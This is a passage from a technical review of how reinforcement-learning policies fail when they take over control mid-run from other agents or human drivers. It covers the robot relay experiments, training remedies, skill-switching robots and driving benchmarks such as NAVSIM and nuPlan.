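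| Humanoid: method of the stranger | Stranger, from its own states | SAC continues | TD3 continues | PPO continues | SA-PPO continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 65.1% |
| TD3 | 0.6% | 33.6% | 60.5% | 78.4% | 67.5% |
| PPO | 3.9% | 48.8% | 77.8% | 81.6% | 63.2% |
| SA-PPO | 0.1% | 83.8% | 96.2% | 92.9% | 77.0% |

These averages combine pairings with very different results. When SAC agents took over from other SAC agents, the standard deviation was 33.9 percentage points, so some agents must have performed well after taking over from certain agents and very badly after taking over from others.

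SA-PPO agents hardly ever fell when continuing from their own states, yet they left the hardest states for other agents. A skilful predecessor therefore doesn't guarantee an easy start, and a mediocre one may even help. Lan and colleagues trained 40 SAC agents with randomly chosen settings and had the original SAC agents take over from the best ten. The original agents fell from only 16.6% of those states. The researchers suggest that some of the ten moved more slowly, which made their states easier to continue from.

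SAC agents did better with the simpler robots, falling over from between 15% and 27% of strangers' states in Walker2d and between 24% and 33% in Hopper. PPO agents still fell from more than half of the states in both. Failure rates were lower in Ant, ranging from 2% to 10% across all sixteen combinations of methods, against reference rates of about 1%. Lan and colleagues attributed these low rates to Ant's four legs.

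When SAC agents took over from other SAC agents in Humanoid, they fell within 50 steps from 21% of the states and within 100 steps from 31%. About four-fifths of the failures happened within those 100 steps, which last 1.5 seconds at the simulator's standard setting.

The simulator's definition of a fall might have been too strict, so the researchers let the robots carry on after the point where the simulator would have stopped them. They counted a failure only if the agent earned less than 500 points of reward, when about 2,800 was normal. SAC agents still failed when starting from 31% of other SAC agents' states and 82% of SA-PPO agents' states.

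### Why they fell

Watching the robots run suggested an explanation. Each SAC agent balanced by holding its upper body in a particular posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent that took over the robot in another agent's posture had to change to its own without losing balance, which it had never practised.

Lan and colleagues also plotted 5,000 states from six Humanoid agents with t-SNE, which turns long lists of measurements into a flat map that places similar states close together. The six agents' states formed separate groups with almost no overlap, even for agents trained with the same method. t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the map is weak evidence of how different the states were.

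Unfamiliar states cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers report the same separation for all four robots, yet Ant rarely fell. An agent controlling a four-legged robot such as Ant can usually recover from a poor move, whereas a few poor moves with Humanoid can make recovery impossible.

Training against altered observations did not solve the problem. In Humanoid, SA-PPO agents fell less often than plain PPO agents, but still fell from at least 63% of the states left by stranger agents. In Walker2d, ATLA-PPO agents did slightly worse than plain PPO agents. This training prepares an agent for small errors in what it observes while the robot stays on its usual path. A stranger agent leaves the robot in a different state, and the agent taking over can fail even if it observes that state perfectly.

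*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) treats the postures as one case of a wider problem called policy confounding. Its main example is a maze in which the agent receives a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of that colour. A trained agent always takes one path for green and another for purple, so it can forget the signal and rely on its position. When the researchers added ice that made it slip from one path to the other, the agent could no longer choose the right goal. A humanoid agent may similarly rely on its usual posture to tell where it is in its stride.

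A later paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggests that the training calculation affects how easily such habits form. It compared agents that learned from the estimated value of each action with agents that learned from its advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the policy would usually achieve from that state. In three simple environments, the agents trained on advantages coped much better away from their usual paths. Using advantages can't be enough to solve the problem in Humanoid, because PPO normally uses them already, and PPO agents were among the worst at continuing from states that other agents had reached.

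Racing drones show similar memorization. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports that when a policy had trained on a single track, adding a gate on the path it already flew was enough to make it crash.

### Training from strangers' states and from old ones

An obvious remedy is to train agents from states that other agents have reached. Lan and colleagues trained up to sixteen SAC agents as partners, then started about nine in ten of a new SAC agent's training runs from states in the partners' better runs. The table shows how often the new agent fell in Humanoid when tested with agents that were not among its partners. The last row shows Self-Trajectory Augmentation, a method that requires less computation.

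| Training of the SAC agent | Falls from SAC strangers' states | Falls from SA-PPO strangers' states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| 1 partner | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 partners | 41.5% | 78.8% |
| 4 partners | 24.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 partners | 11.4% | 59.9% |
| 16 partners | 13.2% | 58.1% |
| Self-Trajectory Augmentation | 5.8% | 25.2% |

One partner made the results worse, perhaps because the agent adapted too closely to that partner's way of running. But in Hopper, a single partner cut the failure rate with SAC strangers from 32.6% to 19.8%. In Humanoid, the gains levelled off after eight partners. Lan and colleagues think the robot can run in too many styles for a handful of partners to cover. All the partners were also SAC agents, which may be why SA-PPO strangers remained difficult.

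Self-Trajectory Augmentation needs no partners. The agent practises from states that it reached itself earlier in training, when its policy was different. The procedure runs as follows:

1. In about one training run in ten, the robot starts from its usual position and may continue for 1,000 steps. In the others it starts from a saved state and continues for at most 100 steps, because most failures come early.
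2. To choose the saved state, the algorithm draws five candidates at random and takes the one with the lowest value estimate, which is a guess at the state the current policy would handle worst.
3. After each run, the algorithm scores every state by the reward that the agent collected over the next 50 steps. It saves a state if its score is in the top 75% of the latest batch, which keeps out most states where the robot was already falling. As the agent improves, the algorithm also stops drawing old states whose scores have become too low.
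4. The agent learns from the new experience in the usual way, and the cycle begins again.

This method cut the failure rate with SAC strangers from 38.0% to 5.8% in Humanoid, from 26.9% to 7.3% in Walker2d and from 32.6% to 9.8% in Hopper. Performance from the usual starting position did not suffer. Humanoid agents starting there fell in 0.45% of runs, compared with 0.62% before. The method used the same three million steps of experience as ordinary training, whereas the version with sixteen partners required training seventeen agents. In Hopper, though, the sixteen partners worked better, lowering the failure rate to 2.6%.

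Much of the gain in Humanoid came from choosing difficult starts. When the algorithm drew one saved state at random instead of comparing five, the failure rate was 19.7% with SAC strangers and 64.2% with SA-PPO strangers. Keeping all past experience for the agent to learn from, without restarting any runs from it, lowered the Humanoid failure rate with SAC strangers only to 34.1%, and it made the agents worse in Walker2d.

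That last result seems to conflict with *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which agents with a more varied store of experience did better from new starting states in small navigation tasks. However, a larger store is not necessarily more varied, because an agent that has settled into one posture mostly adds similar experience. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) instead gets variety by beginning each training run with a period of pure exploration. The agent then starts learning from whatever state it has reached.

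The improvement may be smaller than the best figures indicate, because Lan and colleagues compared several settings of the method on the same strangers they used for the final results. With SA-PPO strangers, the best setting gave 25.2% and the worst 48.5%. Even the 5.8% is about thirteen times the rate at which the same agents fell from their usual start.

### Can an agent's value estimate warn of a fall?

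SAC agents learn a value estimate, a prediction of the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. In Humanoid, it averaged about 590 in the agents' own states. In states left by other SAC agents, it averaged 305 where the agent went on successfully and 103 where it fell. A low estimate therefore gave some warning of a fall, and an agent could compute it before its first move.

The estimate would still be a poor test for accepting control. It was low in nearly all unfamiliar states, including those the agent could handle. Successful continuations from SA-PPO strangers began with an average estimate of 140, slightly below the average of 145 for failures with TD3 strangers. A single cut-off would therefore reject many of those successes or accept many of those failures. In Hopper, the average was 355 for successes and 337 for failures, too close to be of much use.

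In traffic, value estimates may give no warning of failure. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy on a simulated roundabout with combinations of road users that were missing from its training data. The policy's value estimates were similar for familiar and unfamiliar combinations, even when it went on to fail. It had learned only from recorded data, which may explain part of the difference from Humanoid. *FAR* (2026), on robots that retry after a mistake, likewise warns that standard value estimates tend to be too high in unfamiliar failure states, and it learns them more cautiously.

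Another approach is to look for sudden changes. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) compares a robot's current value estimate with the one from several steps earlier and treats a large inconsistency as a sign that the robot's strategy is failing. The method works best if the earlier state was familiar. Just after a handback, the earlier states come from the human's driving, so the comparison may be unreliable when it is most needed.

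### Later work on continuing another policy's run

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2023 experiment. The closest later work is on robots that switch between skills, such as walking and crawling, each with its own policy. One team designs these policies to work together, unlike the independently trained agents in Lan and colleagues' experiment, but switching between them can still fail.

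In *Discovery of skill switching criteria for learning agile quadruped locomotion* (2025), a real four-legged robot failed when its operators switched it directly from bounding to galloping, and its power protection sometimes shut it down. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy trained on walking and obstacle skills separately never learned to connect them. With training on the transitions, the success rate was 98%.

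Variety in that training seems to matter. *REACH* (2026) describes a humanoid that moves between squatting and crawling so that its walking and crawling policies can take over from each other. After training with widely varied conditions, it succeeded in 25 of 25 simulated attempts to get down and 24 of 25 to get up. With less variation, it succeeded in 15 and 17. Xin, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *RPG*, went further and switched policies at random moments during training, so the new policy had to continue from whatever position the robot was in. Only the policy in control learned from the result. They then ran the combined system on a real humanoid.

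Some engineers also choose when to switch. The two-legged robot in *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) waits until both feet are on the ground before it leaves its walking policy, mainly because this looks more natural. Each of its policies receives the previous two actions, and training encourages smooth movement, so a new policy carries on from the old one without a visible jerk. Dependence on past actions is helpful here, although it can make a driving policy repeat a mistake.

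The clearest measurements come from robot arms. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a general-purpose AI model plans a task and hands the arm to a learned policy for the delicate parts. They define the policy's handoff boundary as the set of observations from which the policy succeeds with at least a chosen probability. This resembles a feasible set that allows failure up to a fixed rate.

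The policy trained from varied starting positions near the object succeeded in at least 82% of trials when the gripper started within 40 mm of a training path, and in 59% when it started more than 60 mm away. An older system, whose policy was trained on whole tasks, repositioned the arm after a failed attempt and called the policy again. The gripper was then on average 80 mm from the training paths, and 37% of those episodes succeeded. Distance may not explain the whole drop, because some of the second attempts may have come from harder scenes.

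Fang and colleagues also measured the benefits of a better policy and a better handoff separately. The older system completed 72% of tasks. Giving its planner rules about where to place the arm before the handoff raised this to 86% without changing its policy. Replacing only the policy raised it to 93%, and doing both raised it to 98.4%. The placement rules resemble GM's request that drivers centre the car before Super Cruise accepts control.

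*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) offers a more distant comparison, in which 15 language models continued partly finished reasoning. In one test, ten of the models tried problems they almost never solved alone, starting from the openings of stronger models' solutions. None solved more than 9.2% of the shared mathematics problems. In another, models had to continue after misleading text was inserted into their own reasoning on problems that every model could solve. They still solved 75% of the mathematics problems on average. As with the robots, though, performance on an undisturbed run was a poor guide to performance after a disturbance. The model with the best ordinary score solved only 33%, while a much smaller model solved 98%.

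### How far the results apply to cars

A car does not fall over if its policy is slow to act, so in that respect it is closer to Ant than to Humanoid. At motorway speed, however, it may have little more time than Humanoid. Suppose the roadworks driver's car is 1.8 m wide and travelling at 25 m/s in a 3.5 m lane, half a metre left of centre and pointing one degree to the left. It drifts sideways at about 0.44 m/s and reaches the line in 0.8 seconds, about as long as 50 steps of Humanoid. Crossing the line is harmless if the next lane is empty but may cause a crash if a lorry is there. The robots had no other traffic around them, so only their own movement could make a state more dangerous.

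The simulator also gave the robots' agents the exact position and speed of every joint, whereas a car has to estimate its own position and the movement of other vehicles from its sensors. A driving policy could therefore fail after a handback for reasons the experiment excluded, such as an outdated position estimate or a memory full of the human's actions.

Some features of the experiment probably exaggerate the risk to cars. In ordinary training, every run started from nearly the same position, while developers can train a driving policy on many roads and in many situations. More varied training can make a large difference even for a humanoid. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated humanoid trained to recover its balance got up from all five starting poses, including lying on its back, as long as nobody pushed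 it. Lan and colleagues also picked the moment of transfer at random, whereas a driver can wait for a straight road and a steady car.

Running is also the same task throughout, so no agent had to take over a half-finished manoeuvre. *Do Not Restart* (2026) examines the problem of taking over unfinished work for language-model agents that use software tools. An agent that continues another's work has to finish what remains without undoing or repeating what is already done. Similarly, a driver who hands over control halfway through an overtake leaves the system a manoeuvre to finish, and the car's position and speed only partly reveal what remains to be done.

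No human drove before any of the agents took over, which may or may not affect the results. Every tested state also came from one of a stranger agent's better runs, so the results may not apply when a driver hands back control just after misjudging a bend, when safe driving is still possible but the run so far has been poor.

*FailPoint-X* (2026) tests robot arms in states of this kind by restarting policies in the middle of recorded failures. In one example, which the researchers chose because it showed a clear contrast, a robot had put a book in the wrong place. The original policy had not corrected the mistake after 1,200 steps, while two policies trained on data from human takeovers corrected it in fewer than 190.

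## Does it matter whether a human or another policy had control before?

Lan and colleagues' robots took over only from other trained agents, whereas a driving policy usually takes over from a person. Because a state includes the policy's memory and the intentions of nearby drivers, a given policy has the same chance of continuing safely from exactly the same state, whoever drove before. The previous driver can affect q(s), the share of handbacks that happen in each state, but not the failure probability f(s).

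The policy observes only part of the state, though. Two handbacks can produce the same camera images and speed readings but carry different risks, for example because a driver in the next lane has different expectations in each case, which the cameras cannot show.

### How a human predecessor differs from a policy

Human drivers and policies leave cars in different places. Much of the evidence comes from self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which one policy drives many simulated cars and learns by interacting with copies of itself. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) started cars from recorded human states and let a self-play policy drive them for eight seconds. Even the closest of 32 attempts was on average 6.1 m from the human's path, compared with 1.5 m for a model trained on human recordings. Some of that distance may be because the policy did not know where the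 human was going.

Humans and policies also give up control for different reasons. A person may hand back control because the road has become dull, a message has arrived or the driving has become too difficult. A policy gives up control when a rule requires it, such as at the edge of the area it can drive in, and engineers can look up that rule.

A human may also hand back control partway through an interaction with another driver. Suppose a driver slows and waves to let a van merge, then presses the button to resume automated driving. The system detects the van but not the driver's offer to let it in. Another policy could pass on its plan to yield as data, but the human's plan is only in the driver's head.

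Self-play policies may be especially poor at finishing such exchanges, because they develop their own conventions. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The side road had a give-way line. The same policy drove both cars and never crashed, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. If a person approaching on the side road handed control to this policy, it might pull out in front of a driver who has priority and does not expect to brake.

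The same policies sometimes got stuck while passing another vehicle. An oncoming car and the policy's car both braked, and neither cleared the way. A human who hands over halfway through an overtake could leave the policy in this position.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) measured how much self-play policies depend on familiar partners. A planner trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed a standard programmed rule, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may also fail to coordinate safely with people.

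Finally, a human may still be acting on the controls. A policy stops steering the moment the software disconnects it, but a driver can keep a hand on the wheel or a foot on the accelerator. Lu and colleagues represent this with a switch and a weight for each party. If both switches are on, the steering command is

u = K_d u_d + K_a u_a,

where u_d and u_a are the driver's and the automation's commands and K_d and K_a are their weights. Suppose the roadworks driver still holds the wheel one degree to the left while the system asks for one degree to the right. With equal weights the commands cancel, and the car continues to drift towards the next lane. The opposite mistake is also possible in this scheme. If the driver lets go before the automation has engaged, both switches are off and nobody is steering.

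A driver's hand on the wheel could also disrupt a policy that relies on its commands having their full effect. Sisask and colleagues multiplied their policies' steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1 during training. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. A driver's grip could change the effect of a command by far more than 10%, but nobody appears to have tested these policies with a driver holding the wheel.

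### Four combinations of predecessor and successor

The effect of the predecessor should depend on how the policy taking over learned to drive.

| Who drove before | A policy trained on human recordings takes over | A policy trained on its own simulated driving takes over |
|---|---|---|
| A human | Ordinary states should be familiar | Ordinary states may be strange, unless training covered a wide range of starts |
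| Another policy | States may be strange if the other policy has habits that people lack | States may be strange unless both policies learned similar habits |

None of this helps much after an emergency. Wu and colleagues describe recorded driving as mostly steady lane following, gentle curves and routine stops, so a policy trained on it gets few examples of a car that has just swerved. A self-play policy also encounters fewer such states as it improves. If a person swerves around a dog and then hands control to the system, the car may be at an angle that is rare in either policy's training.

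The two kinds of training also overlap. *SHRED* (2026) divides self-play systems into those that begin each training run from a recorded human state and those that generate their own starting positions. A policy of the first type learns from its own driving but regularly practises from states that human drivers reached. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), one such system, trained on thousands of recorded Waymo scenes, reached its goal more than 99% of the time with few collisions.

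No one appears to have directly tested either of the combinations in which another policy drives the car first. Lan and colleagues' experiment is the nearest equivalent for policies trained on their own experience, but it used walking robots. When a human drives first, most of the evidence comes from recordings, in which a researcher rather than the driver picks the moment of transfer. No study seems to have compared human and policy predecessors on the same roads with the same successor. Such a study would need to sample states from both predecessors at matching points and restart the successor from each state, both with its memory kept and with it cleared.

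### Tests that begin from a human's driving

Several standard benchmarks already include a crude handback. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) introduced nuPlan, which starts its simulation from a moment in a recorded human drive. In closed-loop mode, the planner under test then drives the car. The other vehicles start with their recorded positions and speeds, then either repeat the recording or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat the recording.

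TerraZero, a self-play policy trained on recorded maps but no recorded driving, has the highest score in Wu and colleagues' comparison on val14, a set of 14 common types of nuPlan scene. This suggests that the states human drivers leave are not a serious problem for self-play policies. The table also gives scores on InterPlan, which adds roadworks, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and similar difficulties to nuPlan scenes. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

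| Planner | How it was made | val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | self-play | 94.2 | 70.9 |
| Gigaflow | self-play | 93.8 | not reported |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.1 | 42 |
| FlowDrive | imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 82.7 | 25.8 |
| Urban Driver | imitation | 53.1 | 4 |

*CaRL* (2025) points out that Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, had trained on maps from CARLA, so neither the roads nor the human drivers were familiar to it. Evidently, a well-trained self-play policy can handle the ordinary states that human drivers leave, probably because its training is varied. TerraZero places cars at random and varies their size, their handling and the traffic around them. In terms of the ratio C from earlier, this gives some weight to most ordinary states. However, every car still starts in a lane, clear of collisions and in compliance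 with the traffic rules.

The imitation planners may have begun well and gone wrong later, as errors compounded, so these scores don't show that they had trouble with the handback itself. A test of handback would count failures in the first few seconds separately, instead of giving a single score for the whole drive. The score is also not a simple comparison with people. Replaying the human's recorded path scores only 82, probably because the surrounding simulated cars don't move as the real ones did.

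TerraZero also has an easier task than a real car. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby objects directly. It has no memory, so it keeps no record of how the human drove, although its inputs include the current steering and acceleration. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a policy that drives from camera images, without human paths as examples. The policy outperformed every method it was compared with on a closed-loop benchmark, but on average it completed only half of each route.

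Self-play alone does not guarantee a good result either. Sisask and colleagues started two policies from recorded Waymo states, and the better one collided in 2.2% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Their policies were about a tenth of Gigaflow's size. Of the 56 failures they examined, about a third involved hitting the edge of the road, and in another fifth a vehicle appeared in front of the car or inside it. Some of those starting states were probably not controllable, so failures from them are weak evidence about the policy.

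The InterPlan scores are the closest of these results to a handback in difficult conditions. The imitation planners lose more than half their val14 score, and TerraZero loses about a quarter. But TerraZero's training included similar scenes, with generated roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. InterPlan also changes the car's surroundings rather than the car's own state, so a high score is weak evidence that a planner can handle a car that is sliding or badly angled.

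Waymo's Sim Agents test also gives the policy a short history of human driving. Each recording lasts 9.1 seconds. The model receives the first 1.1 seconds and must simulate the remaining eight for up to 128 road users, so a policy with memory starts with human driving in that memory. The main score measures how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. On vehicles, TerraZero scored 0.740, slightly below the 0.766 of CAT-K, a model trained on human recordings. But TerraZero's vehicles collided far less often when continuing from where the humans had left off, at a rate of 0.6% against 6%.

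The model in this test controls all the traffic, so every driver changes at the same moment. In nuPlan, the other vehicles follow a formula or a recording. A real handback replaces only one driver, while the others keep driving with whatever expectations they had formed. None of these tests includes a person who expects the car to do what its previous driver had indicated, or a human driver who is still holding the wheel.

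### How much of the score belongs to the human?

NAVSIM, another widely used benchmark, comes even closer to testing only the moment of transfer. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the policy receives sensor data from one recorded moment and plans a path a few seconds long. A simulator then moves the car along this path without giving the policy new sensor data, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score penalizes collisions and leaving the road, and rewards progress, comfort and keeping a safe time gap from other vehicles.

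NAVSIM's designers removed scenes that were too easy, and a car that holds its speed and direction scores only 21 out of 100. The recorded human drivers score 94.8. DrivoR, a recent camera-based policy, scores 93.7, so one might conclude that it can take over from a human almost perfectly.

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested what the score depends on by replacing DrivoR's camera input with stored information from earlier drives past the same place. This version could not detect the current traffic or the colour of a traffic light, but it still scored 91.1. With neither cameras nor stored information, DrivoR scored 72.9.

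This is partly because the policy also receives the car's speed and acceleration, which come from the human's driving. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes where the version without cameras stopped at a red light or a crosswalk. In most of them, the human was already braking when the test began. The policy only had to keep braking, and many mistakes take longer than four seconds to show.

A benchmark made from competent driving contains many cases in which repeating the last action is right and few in which it is wrong. Copying the last action therefore raises the score here, even though it can prolong a human's mistake.

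The human's speed and acceleration also help the policy only briefly. Löwens and colleagues ran the policies on 14 NAVSIM scenes in RealEngine, a simulator that offers both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The score of the version without cameras fell from 87 in open loop to 72 in closed loop, while the version with cameras went from 87 to 88. They explain that the policy receives the human's speed and acceleration only for its first plan, and after that receives values that result from its own actions. Fourteen scenes are few, but the version with cameras also scored higher on Bench2Drive, with 61 against 35. Every car there starts from rest, so there is no human motion to continue.

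*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, another 2026 paper, also found that scores from recorded human states are an imperfect guide to closed-loop driving. It compared eight methods on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive and found a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that both tests put the methods in the same order. The correlation is strong, but eight methods are a small sample and some changed places. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, where it drove cautiously and lost points for being too slow. NAVSIM's collision score was a weak predictor, with a correlation of only 0.45. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, which left little room to tell them apart.

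Closeness to the human's path can be even more misleading. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, examined the plans a policy called VaVAM made while driving in simulation. The plans were typically 1.2 m from the human's path in drives that ended in a collision, but 2.0 m away in completed drives. A plan can end in a sensible place and still be hard for the car to follow. In VaVAM's plans, 44% of the points broke a limit on turning, acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes).

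Their remedy keeps the end of each plan and smooths the rest so that it joins the car's last few actual positions. On one benchmark, this raised VaVAM's score from 18 to 31 without retraining. They did not test handbacks, where those last positions would initially come from the human's driving. Joining the new plan smoothly to the human's motion could prevent a jerk at the transfer, but it might also delay an urgent correction.

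### Who picks the moment?

Recorded starts are also limited because the human in the recording did not decide to hand back control. The test might begin in the middle of a lane change, when few drivers would hand back control, and leave out the moments when a confused driver would do so. Real handbacks could therefore be easier or harder than the recorded starts.

When drivers hand back control can have a large effect on how often the policy fails. Suppose a policy fails from 0.1% of calm states and from 20% of states in which the driver is in trouble. If 10 out of 1,000 handbacks happen when the driver is in trouble, about three of the 1,000 will fail. If 200 do, about 41 will fail. The policy is the same in both cases, and the drivers may be equally skilled and differ only in when they hand over.

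This makes a simple comparison of handovers from humans and from policies hard to interpret. A person who waits for a straight, empty road will leave an easier state than a policy that gives up control only when it detects a problem. The policy could leave the easier state if it gives up control at a fixed point on the route and the person hands back in a panic.

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest direct comparison, though it uses simulated robot arms. Operators steered an arm into 31 awkward states and then finished each task themselves, which showed that the states were controllable. Another 42 states came from runs in which one of four policies had failed. Six policies, each starting with a fresh memory, then tried to continue from every state.

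On average, the six policies succeeded from 48% of the human-made states and 60% of the policy-made ones. Five did worse from the human-made states, while π0.5 succeeded from 70% of those and 58% of the policy-made ones. The samples are small, and the operators deliberately created rare and difficult situations, which drivers don't do before handing back control, so the results don't show that human drivers leave harder states.

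Selection also affects the policy-made states. The four policies whose failures supplied those states succeeded from 51% of the human-made states and 55% of the policy-made ones. The two policies that supplied none succeeded from 43% and 69%. A policy does badly in states that researchers chose because it had failed there, and this hides part of the difference between human-made and policy-made states.

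A larger set of failures by policies shows how much the choice of states matters. When each of four policies retried from its own failures, it succeeded in 15% to 20% of attempts, while the best of the other policies succeeded in 58% to 70% from the same failures. The relay experiment, whose states came from the predecessors' better runs, gave the opposite result. A system might likewise do worse than a comfortable driver would have done from the same state, but better than a driver who was already struggling.

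### Preparing the car before letting go

Unlike the stranger agents, a human can follow an instruction to steady the vehicle before handing back control. If drivers reliably did this, most handbacks would start from the middle of the lane at a sensible speed, and the relay results would matter much less for cars. GM's instructions for Super Cruise rely on this idea.

Researchers who train robots with human help have adopted similar rules. In *Res-HIL* (2026), an operator can override a robot hand's policy at any time, and releases control once the robot is back in a state from which it can recover. In *RaC* (2025), software overlays the operator's camera view with a map of where the robot's gripper was most often during earlier demonstrations, and the operator brings the gripper back to one of these familiar areas.

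Other systems return the robot to an earlier state. In *Genie Centurion* (2025), the operator presses a button to make the robot retrace its movements to a point within the past three seconds, then demonstrates a correction. *ARMADA* (2025) also rewinds the robot, and over three rounds of training its success rate improved more than four times as much as an earlier method's. However, much of this improvement comes from better training examples, so it doesn't show how much more safely a policy continues after any one handover from the operator.

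Li and colleagues found that π0.5 completed 64% of tasks from the awkward states and 74% when it started 30 steps earlier, before the situation had become so bad. When a separate correction policy controlled the arm from the awkward states for 30 steps before π0.5 resumed, the success rate rose to 71%. The correction policy moved the arm towards states that π0.5 could handle, as a careful driver would do with a car before handing back control.

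A car cannot retrace its last three seconds in traffic, so the driver has to reach a better state by driving forwards. Drivers also don't know which states are familiar to the policy. A centred, steady car is a reasonable guess for a policy trained on ordinary driving, but it may not be enough if the policy's memory still contains a swerve, or if the van's driver is still waiting for the promised gap. A driver who has fainted or is overwhelmed cannot follow the instruction.

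## What do driving tests from displaced and unstable starting states show?

When a driver hands back control without steadying the car first, the car may be off-centre, at an angle or even sliding. Researchers can test this by putting a car in such a state and letting the policy drive. A displaced car whose tyres still grip will go where the policy steers it, but a sliding car may not. Nearby traffic makes recovery harder in both cases because it limits where the car can go.

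### Starting beside the usual path

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes an early test of this kind. The policy learned from about 60 days of recorded human driving and received a simplified overhead picture of the road instead of camera images. The researchers started a simulated car ahead of a bend in 20 ways, varying its speed, heading and distance from the lane's centre. A version trained only by imitation recovered from none of these starts, though from ordinary starts it followed lanes and stopped at red lights without trouble.

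The researchers then added altered recordings to the training data. They shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the human had gone. Every version trained on these examples recovered from the slower half of the 20 starts. The two versions that recovered from all 20 were also trained with less weight on copying the human and more on avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

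On ordinary recordings, the plain imitation version predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version did, so it would have scored better on an open-loop test even though it could not recover.

### Displaced starts in current benchmarks

A camera-based policy is harder to test in this way, because nobody recorded images from half a metre to the left of where the human drove. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, solve this for the second version of NAVSIM by building a three-dimensional model of each recorded scene and rendering the missing views. Their test has two stages:

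1. The policy receives a real recorded moment and plans four seconds of driving, which a simulator carries out.
2. The policy plans again from about a dozen synthetic starts around the place the human had reached after those four seconds. The starts lie up to 2 m to either side, in steps of half a metre, and at 5 m intervals along the road.

Each synthetic start includes a record of recent motion, taken from the best-matching path in a collection of human driving. The policy therefore begins with a human's motion as its recent history, as it might after a handback. Cao and colleagues exclude histories in which the car's heading differs by more than 20 degrees from the original driver's. They also exclude starts in which the car has already hit something, left the road, entered the wrong lane or run a red light.

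The public test set, navhard, has 450 real moments and 5,462 synthetic ones. The table shows scores out of 100, first for the real moments and then for the synthetic ones. The CodeWAM results are from *CodeWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the others are from the public leaderboard as of March 2026.

| Planner | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Keeping to the lane | Overall |
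|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules, with exact map and positions) | 94.4 → 90.5 | 98.8 → 90.6 | 99.3 → 74.2 | 56.6 |
| DrivoR | 99.1 → 92.3 | 98.2 → 91.6 | 94.8 → 56.0 | 54.5 |
| CodeWAM | 95.6 → 89.9 | 96.4 → 88.1 | 97.1 → 60.8 | 50.6 |
| Latent TransFuser (an older camera-based policy) | 96.2 → 77.7 | 79.5 → 70.2 | 94.2 → 45.4 | 25.1 |
| Constant speed and direction | 88.8 → 83.2 | 42.8 → 59.1 | 78.6 → 47.9 | 11.4 |

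The overall score is the product of the two stage scores, so a planner that scored 75 in both would get about 56. Chen and colleagues list Latent TransFuser at 23.1, so their overall scores may not be exactly comparable with the leaderboard's.

Every learned planner did worse from the synthetic starts. Lane keeping fell most, partly because a car that starts 2 m to one side needs time to return. But PDM-Closed scored 74.2 from the same starts, so the learned planners could have done better.

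Poor rendering explains little of the drop. When Cao and colleagues gave Latent TransFuser rendered copies of the real views, its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0, but with the displaced views it fell to 44.2. Displacement may not explain all of the remaining drop, because the second stage also takes place four seconds later, when the car may face a different task. A car that held its speed and direction stayed on the road more often in the second stage than in the first, perhaps because fewer of the second-stage starts called for a turn.

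The overall score also says little about large displacements. If d is the distance from a synthetic start to the place where the policy's first plan ended, the start's weight is proportional to

exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ² = 0.1.

If distances are in metres and the first plan ended exactly where the human did, a start 0.5 m to the side counts 29% as much as one with no offset. A start 1 m to the side counts less than 1% as much, and one 2 m to the side has practically no effect.

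This weighting suits a benchmark meant to predict how a policy would do if it kept driving. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated with a closed-loop score at 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. A handback test could use the same starts but would weight each one by how often human drivers leave a car in that state. It would also need to let the policy replan. In pseudo-simulation, the policy makes one plan from each start and the simulator follows it for four seconds, so the test cannot show whether the policy would correct a poor first plan.

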